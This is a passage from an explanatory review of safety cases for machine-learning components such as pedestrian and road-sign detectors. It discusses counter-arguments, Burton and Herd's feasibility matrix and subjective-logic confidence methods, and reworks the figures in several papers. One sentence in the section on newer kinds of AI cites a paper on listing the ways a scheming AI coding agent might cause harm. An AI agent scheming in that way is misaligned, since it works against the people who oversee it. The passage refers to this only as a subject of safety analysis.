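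A year of field monitoring in daylight is little help in predicting how the detector will handle headlight glare, so each extension takes the shuttle into conditions where the operator has less data. The operator also discovers unknown triggering conditions only when the shuttle encounters them, possibly with people nearby. The first permission therefore has to be narrow enough that an unexpected error is unlikely to hurt anyone.

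*A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* extends claim points by proposing "operational claim points" that link the design-time argument to a separate argument about safety in operation.

### Writing down the case against

A team that wants to release a system can easily collect evidence in its favour and overlook the rest. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists this confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with assurance done after the fact and safety cases treated as a paperwork exercise. Hawkins expects a better process to help more than new notations and tools.

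A team can guard against confirmation bias by writing counter-arguments into the safety case. For the monitor that flags unfamiliar images, a counter-argument might be that most of last month's misses were on images it rated as familiar. The team would have to refute this with evidence, weaken its claim or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Reviewers could then judge the team's answer because it would be on record.

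Engineers already have some tools for this. Version 3 of the Goal Structuring Notation allows "dialectic" arguments, which include challenges to claims. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how Assurance 2.0, a framework for building safety cases, uses "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. Few practitioners may use the framework, however. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which no more than two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. The sample is small, and others may write down objections without using the framework. With any method, a team can record only the objections that someone has thought of.

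### Which systems a team can make a convincing case for

Burton and Herd concluded in 2023 that the prospects depend on how well engineers understand the environment and task, and how well they understand the system:

| | Environment and task well understood | Environment and task poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **System well understood** | Possible for at least one simple function | May eventually be possible, with continuous assurance |
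| **System poorly understood** | Might be possible | "Not conceivable" with current methods |

The simple function, which Burton and other colleagues studied in 2021, was a component for controlling a car's chassis. It used a learning method that classifies each input by comparing it with stored prototypes. Burton and Herd consider the resulting case convincing and comprehensive because the engineers could determine the relevant properties of the environment and the model with high certainty.

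A pedestrian detector for city streets seems to belong in the bottom right cell because it is a deep network whose errors are hard to explain, and nobody can fully specify its task or environment. Burton has since looked for ways to strengthen the methods. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) identify extensions to conventional safety assurance and write that combining them in one framework "may go some way" to reducing the gaps in assurance for autonomous AI-based systems.

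Some newer kinds of AI may make it even harder to build a convincing safety case. In end-to-end driving, one network turns sensor data directly into steering and braking, so there may be no separate pedestrian detector with its own safety contract to test. Agentic systems plan and carry out tasks in many steps, which makes it harder to list the situations they will face. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* similarly argues that engineers can list the ways a scheming AI coding agent might cause harm, and plausibly prevent them, more easily than they can for a future superintelligence.

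The 2023 verdict need not be permanent. It applied only to the methods of its time, and an operator can reduce uncertainty by limiting where and how fast its cars drive. But the verdict is hard to test, because Burton and Herd never say how much uncertainty counts as "high". Two assessors could disagree, for example, about a shuttle that uses a deep network and follows a fixed route through a town centre at 20 km/h. One might consider its environment well understood because the route is short and fully mapped, while the other might not, because anyone can walk into the road. They would then reach opposite conclusions about whether a convincing safety case was possible. Even a successful safety case could not refute the verdict, because the verdict's defenders could reply that the uncertainty must have been low.

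A measure of complexity might help to set a threshold. Burton and Herd suggest using the number of examples needed to learn a task, but that number depends partly on the model's complexity, which is hard to measure. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* treats the complexity of the task and environment, the data and the model as continuous scales, and asks whether this would help engineers judge what level of safety they can achieve. Such scales would avoid a sharp division between high and low complexity, but a regulator would still have to decide at what point to refuse permission.

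The 2023 paper also has no case study. Burton and Herd illustrate their method with pedestrian recognition but report no results from a real detector, and they call for use cases of varying complexity. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) uses their account of environment, observations and system to introduce SACRED, a method for analysing the safety of autonomous trains, but it does not test their conclusion.

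*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) instead estimates the separate doubts and combines them. It uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, to connect doubts about the data, machine learning model and environment to the goals of a safety argument. To estimate the model's uncertainty, it runs the detector repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. However, a detector can give the same wrong answer every time, so consistent outputs do not prove that it has learned to recognise everyone it will encounter.

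## Putting numbers on the remaining doubt: subjective logic

Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds. A detector that finds 49 of 50 pedestrians and one that finds 4,900 of 5,000 both have a recall of 98%. The second result deserves more confidence, but the percentage doesn't show this. Burton and Herd wanted a way to account for such differences throughout a safety argument, along with doubts about the data and the assumptions. They chose subjective logic, a calculus that Audun Jøsang of the University of Oslo developed. It extends probabilistic logic by expressing uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, as Jøsang explained in *Subjective Logic* (2013).

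### Opinions

An opinion on a claim has three parts that add up to one. If r observations support the claim and s count against it, then:

belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

For 49 pedestrians found and one missed, this gives a belief of 0.94, a disbelief of 0.02 and an uncertainty of 0.04. For 4,900 found and 100 missed, the uncertainty is 0.0004. With no observations, the uncertainty is 1.

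An opinion also has a base rate, the probability someone would assign to the claim without any evidence. Engineers usually set it to 0.5. The expected value, or best single estimate, is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. In the small test, that is 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.96.

Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each true rate is. At a base rate of 0.5, its two parameters are r + 1 and s + 1. Engineers get the same curve if they start by treating every rate as equally plausible and then update with Bayes' rule. For the small test, 95% of the probability lies between about 0.90 and 0.995, and for the large one between 0.976 and 0.984.

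### Discounting a measurement

These formulas cover only the doubt that comes from a small sample. For other doubts, Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, used an operation called trust discounting. If t is the belief that a measurement is trustworthy, then:

new belief = t × old belief

new disbelief = t × old disbelief

new uncertainty = 1 − new belief − new disbelief

With t = 0.9, the opinion from the small test becomes 0.85, 0.02 and 0.13. Distrust of the test reduces the weight of its result, but does not count as evidence that the detector is bad.

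Herd and Burton tried this on a network that classifies German road signs. They imagined it in a car that drives itself on motorways and hands control back to the driver at roadworks, so a missed construction sign could be dangerous. The network recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%.

They then discounted this result for calibration, which is how well the network's predicted probabilities match the outcomes. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes. The score was 0.004, where zero is perfect, and they used it as the degree of disbelief in the claim that the network was well calibrated.

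| | Printed opinion (belief, disbelief, uncertainty) | Printed "95%" interval | Recalculated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall alone | 0.975, 0.021, 0.004 | 0.956–0.991 | 0.962–0.989 |
| Discounted for calibration | 0.971, 0.021, 0.01 | 0.94–0.994 | 0.943–0.992 |

Herd and Burton recommend the lower end of the second interval, 94%, as a cautious estimate. The paper contains two errors, but they nearly cancel out, and the estimate is still 94% when both are corrected. The first error is that both printed intervals are really 99% intervals, which makes them too wide. The second is that the uncertainty about calibration is printed as 0.0002, which makes the second interval too narrow. That value fits the whole test set of 12,629 images, whereas the 480 construction signs give 2/482, or about 0.004. *Machine Learning Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, a plain-language version from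 Fraunhofer IKS, gives about 95%, which is the result of using a true 95% interval without correcting the 0.0002.

A less obvious problem is that the ten misses lower the estimate twice. They count as disbelief, and they also worsen the Brier score, which reduces trust in the test.

The last discount was for data coverage, the share of listed combinations of conditions (time of day, fog, wet road and so on) that appear in the data. Herd and Burton tried a range of values for coverage rather than measuring it. The lower limit stayed at 0.94 for coverage of 99.9% or more but fell to 0.91 at 99% and 0.70 at 90%, so the cautious 94% holds only if coverage is almost perfect.

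The limit falls so quickly because discounting shrinks the effective size of the test. At 90% coverage, the uncertainty is about 0.11, as if the team had tested 17 signs instead of 480. It is hard to say whether 0.70 is the right limit, because coverage counts combinations and ignores how often they occur. Suppose the network misses every sign in the missing combinations and finds at least 96.2% of signs elsewhere. Its overall recall is at least about 0.87 if those combinations make up 10% of driving, but could be as low as 0.58 if they make up 40%. The method gives a limit of 0.70 in both cases. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still have to test how well discounted distributions match the actual statistical uncertainty.

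### When more tests do not help

*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) also uses subjective logic to judge how confidently a team can conclude from test results that a component meets a safety requirement. In an invented example, a component passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%, against a target of 98%. If sample size were the only source of doubt, the lower limit on the true pass rate would be 99.4%. But some labels may be wrong, and the test data may not represent real operation.

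Suppose these doubts reduce the team's belief in the test to 98.5%. With a base rate of 0.5, trust discounting then lowers the estimate to about 98.8% and the lower limit to about 96%, so the tests no longer show that the component meets its target.

A belief of 98.5% in the test leaves an uncertainty of 0.015, so 40,000 tests count for no more than about 130 fully trusted ones. Another million tests from the same source would hardly raise that number. To raise the lower limit to 98%, the team would have to increase its belief in the test to about 99.4%, for example by checking more labels or comparing the test data with recordings from the road.

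### From assumptions to guarantees

Trust discounting deals with doubt about a measurement. A safety contract also depends on assumptions about the conditions of use, and these may not hold. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, handled this with conditional deduction, which extends a basic rule of probability:

P(guarantees met) = P(assumptions hold) × P(guarantees met if they hold) + P(assumptions fail) × P(guarantees met if they fail)

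A safety argument with this structure needs evidence that the component works when the assumptions hold and that the system stays safe when they don't, for instance by detecting the problem and switching the function off.

The example again uses road signs. It assumes that the camera works properly and the weather is within the specified range. Nobody measured how often these assumptions hold, so the authors converted a verbal judgement, "very likely true with high confidence", into an opinion. In a test, the network found 500 of 510 construction signs. The authors assumed that nothing was known about the fallback.

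| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.911 | 0.78 |
| The network finds the signs if they hold | 0.977 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| The fallback works if they fail | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| The function meets its safety requirement | 0.89 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.98 | 0.896 |

The expected value in the last row is surprisingly high. With the expected values of the three inputs, the ordinary rule gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or about 0.94. The result would be 0.89 if the fallback never worked and 0.98 if it always did. The published figure is therefore what the rule would give if the fallback almost always worked, even though nothing is known about how often it does.

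The reason is the base rate. The last opinion has an expected value of 0.98 only if its base rate is about 0.98, because 0.89 + 0.98 × 0.092 = 0.98. The deduction operator does not use 0.5 here but derives the conclusion's base rate, a, from the opinions on the two branches:

a = 0.5 × (0.977 + 0.004a) + 0.5 × a

The first term covers the case where the assumptions hold, and the second covers the case where they fail. The opinion about the fallback is pure uncertainty, so its expected value is a. Solving the equation gives a = 0.98, which comes entirely from the network's test results. In effect, the operator uses the network's performance in good conditions in place of the missing knowledge about the fallback.

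As a result, a team that was 90% sure its assumptions were false would still get an expected value of 0.98, although with much more uncertainty. If the base rate in the last row were 0.5, the expected value would be 0.94 and the lower limit would be about 0.80 instead of 0.896. Anyone who uses the method with an unknown fallback should therefore check the base rate before relying on either figure.

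In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) extended deduction to every link in an argument diagram. In their worked example, they are more cautious and assign full disbelief to the conclusion if a premise is false. Doing the same in the road-sign example would lower the expected value to 0.89.

They also assign an uncertainty to each step of reasoning, set at 0.05 in their example. Even with complete confidence in every piece of evidence, belief in the top claim was only 0.86. That figure depends on the 0.05, which they chose for illustration. A real team would need data or expert judgement for every step, and the number of judgements grows with the size of the argument.

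The rules for combining evidence also assume that the pieces are independent, which Herd and colleagues say is often untrue in practice. If a team received two reports on the same 480 road signs and combined them as if they were independent, it would halve its uncertainty without testing another sign.

### One opinion for each situation

A single opinion on a detector can hide large differences between conditions. CUBICS, the 2026 method, therefore divides the operational design domain into situations and forms an opinion for each. Its detector found 65% of people overall but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. For those 22 cases, the uncertainty is 0.083 and the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 10% to 44%. The whole interval is below 65%, so there is already some evidence that fog is a real weakness of the detector. Herd and colleagues would restrict driving in such conditions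 or collect more data.

CUBICS can also learn from a system in use, for example when a detector runs in the background without controlling the car. It splits each observation among the situations the car might be in, according to their probabilities. If fog has a probability of 80% and clear weather 20%, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a failure to the fog record and 0.2 to the clear-weather record. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) addresses a related problem, how to keep confidence in the whole argument up to date.

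In a simulation with eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, the estimates approached the true failure rates over 5,000 cycles. Each combination had a fixed failure rate, and the program always had correct information about which combination applied, so the result confirms that the method works when these assumptions hold.

Mistakes about the situation can do more damage than the paper suggests. Suppose 1% of the 4,242 people in the clear-day images end up in the record for fog at dawn or dusk. This adds about 27 people found and 15 missed, which raises the fog estimate from 25% to about 50%. The uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.03, so the wrong estimate also looks better supported. Herd and colleagues write that such errors mainly make the situations harder to tell apart and do not lead to false precision, but their formula produces false precision in this example.

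When CUBICS combines the situations into one overall opinion, the uncertainty is 21 times as high as when all the people are counted together. The 95% interval widens from about 0.6 percentage points either side to nearly 3. Herd and colleagues think the narrower interval may be overconfident.

Much of the increase comes from dividing up the data. A situation with n of the N people has an uncertainty of about 2/n and a weight of n/N, so it contributes about 2/N to the total. The undivided data set also has an uncertainty of about 2/N, so splitting it into ten situations makes the total roughly ten times as large, even if the detector performs equally well in all of them. If the people were an independent random sample of those the car will meet, the narrow interval would be right for overall recall, however much the situations differed. The extra caution makes sense when the mix of conditions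 on the road may differ from the mix in the data, but the number of situations does not measure how large that difference is.

Finer divisions also leave fewer cases in each situation. The test images contained just one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimates recall there at 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is more sensible than concluding that the detector never detects trucks in fog. But ten conditions with three values each would create 59,049 situations, and most would have little or no data. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping situations in a hierarchy. They also note that the method gives old observations as much weight as new ones, even though a detector's performance can change over time.

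### Whether the scores mean anything

In 2017, the safety researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed proposed techniques for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and showed that these techniques could give implausible results. They also objected that the inventors usually supported a technique with an example that gave a plausible answer, instead of testing it in experiments or on past projects. They wanted more validation before anyone used the confidence scores to help decide whether to release a critical system.

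Herd and colleagues accepted in 2024 that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it computes. They argued that engineers should look for doubts about the evidence and include them in the calculation. This helps when engineers have overlooked a doubt, such as poor labels, but it does not help with the unknown fallback, because Herd and colleagues included that doubt and the operator still produced 0.98.

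Bayesian networks, which BMW has used for this kind of assessment, are an alternative. They can represent dependence directly, so two tests on the same images can share a common cause in the model instead of counting as separate evidence. But engineers have to specify many conditional probabilities, often from judgement alone. In the CUBICS paper, Herd and colleagues argue that a single network for a whole driving system would be too hard to build and maintain, and prefer separate models for each component.

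Researchers could test either approach by calculating intervals for many components before release and comparing them with the failure rates later observed on the road. If the method is sound and there is enough field data to measure those rates precisely, about 95 in 100 of the 95% intervals should contain the observed rate. The two road-sign papers and CUBICS do not include such a comparison. According to a study that Herd and colleagues cite, practitioners worry mainly about the extra effort and the lack of guidance on how to produce and interpret the numbers.
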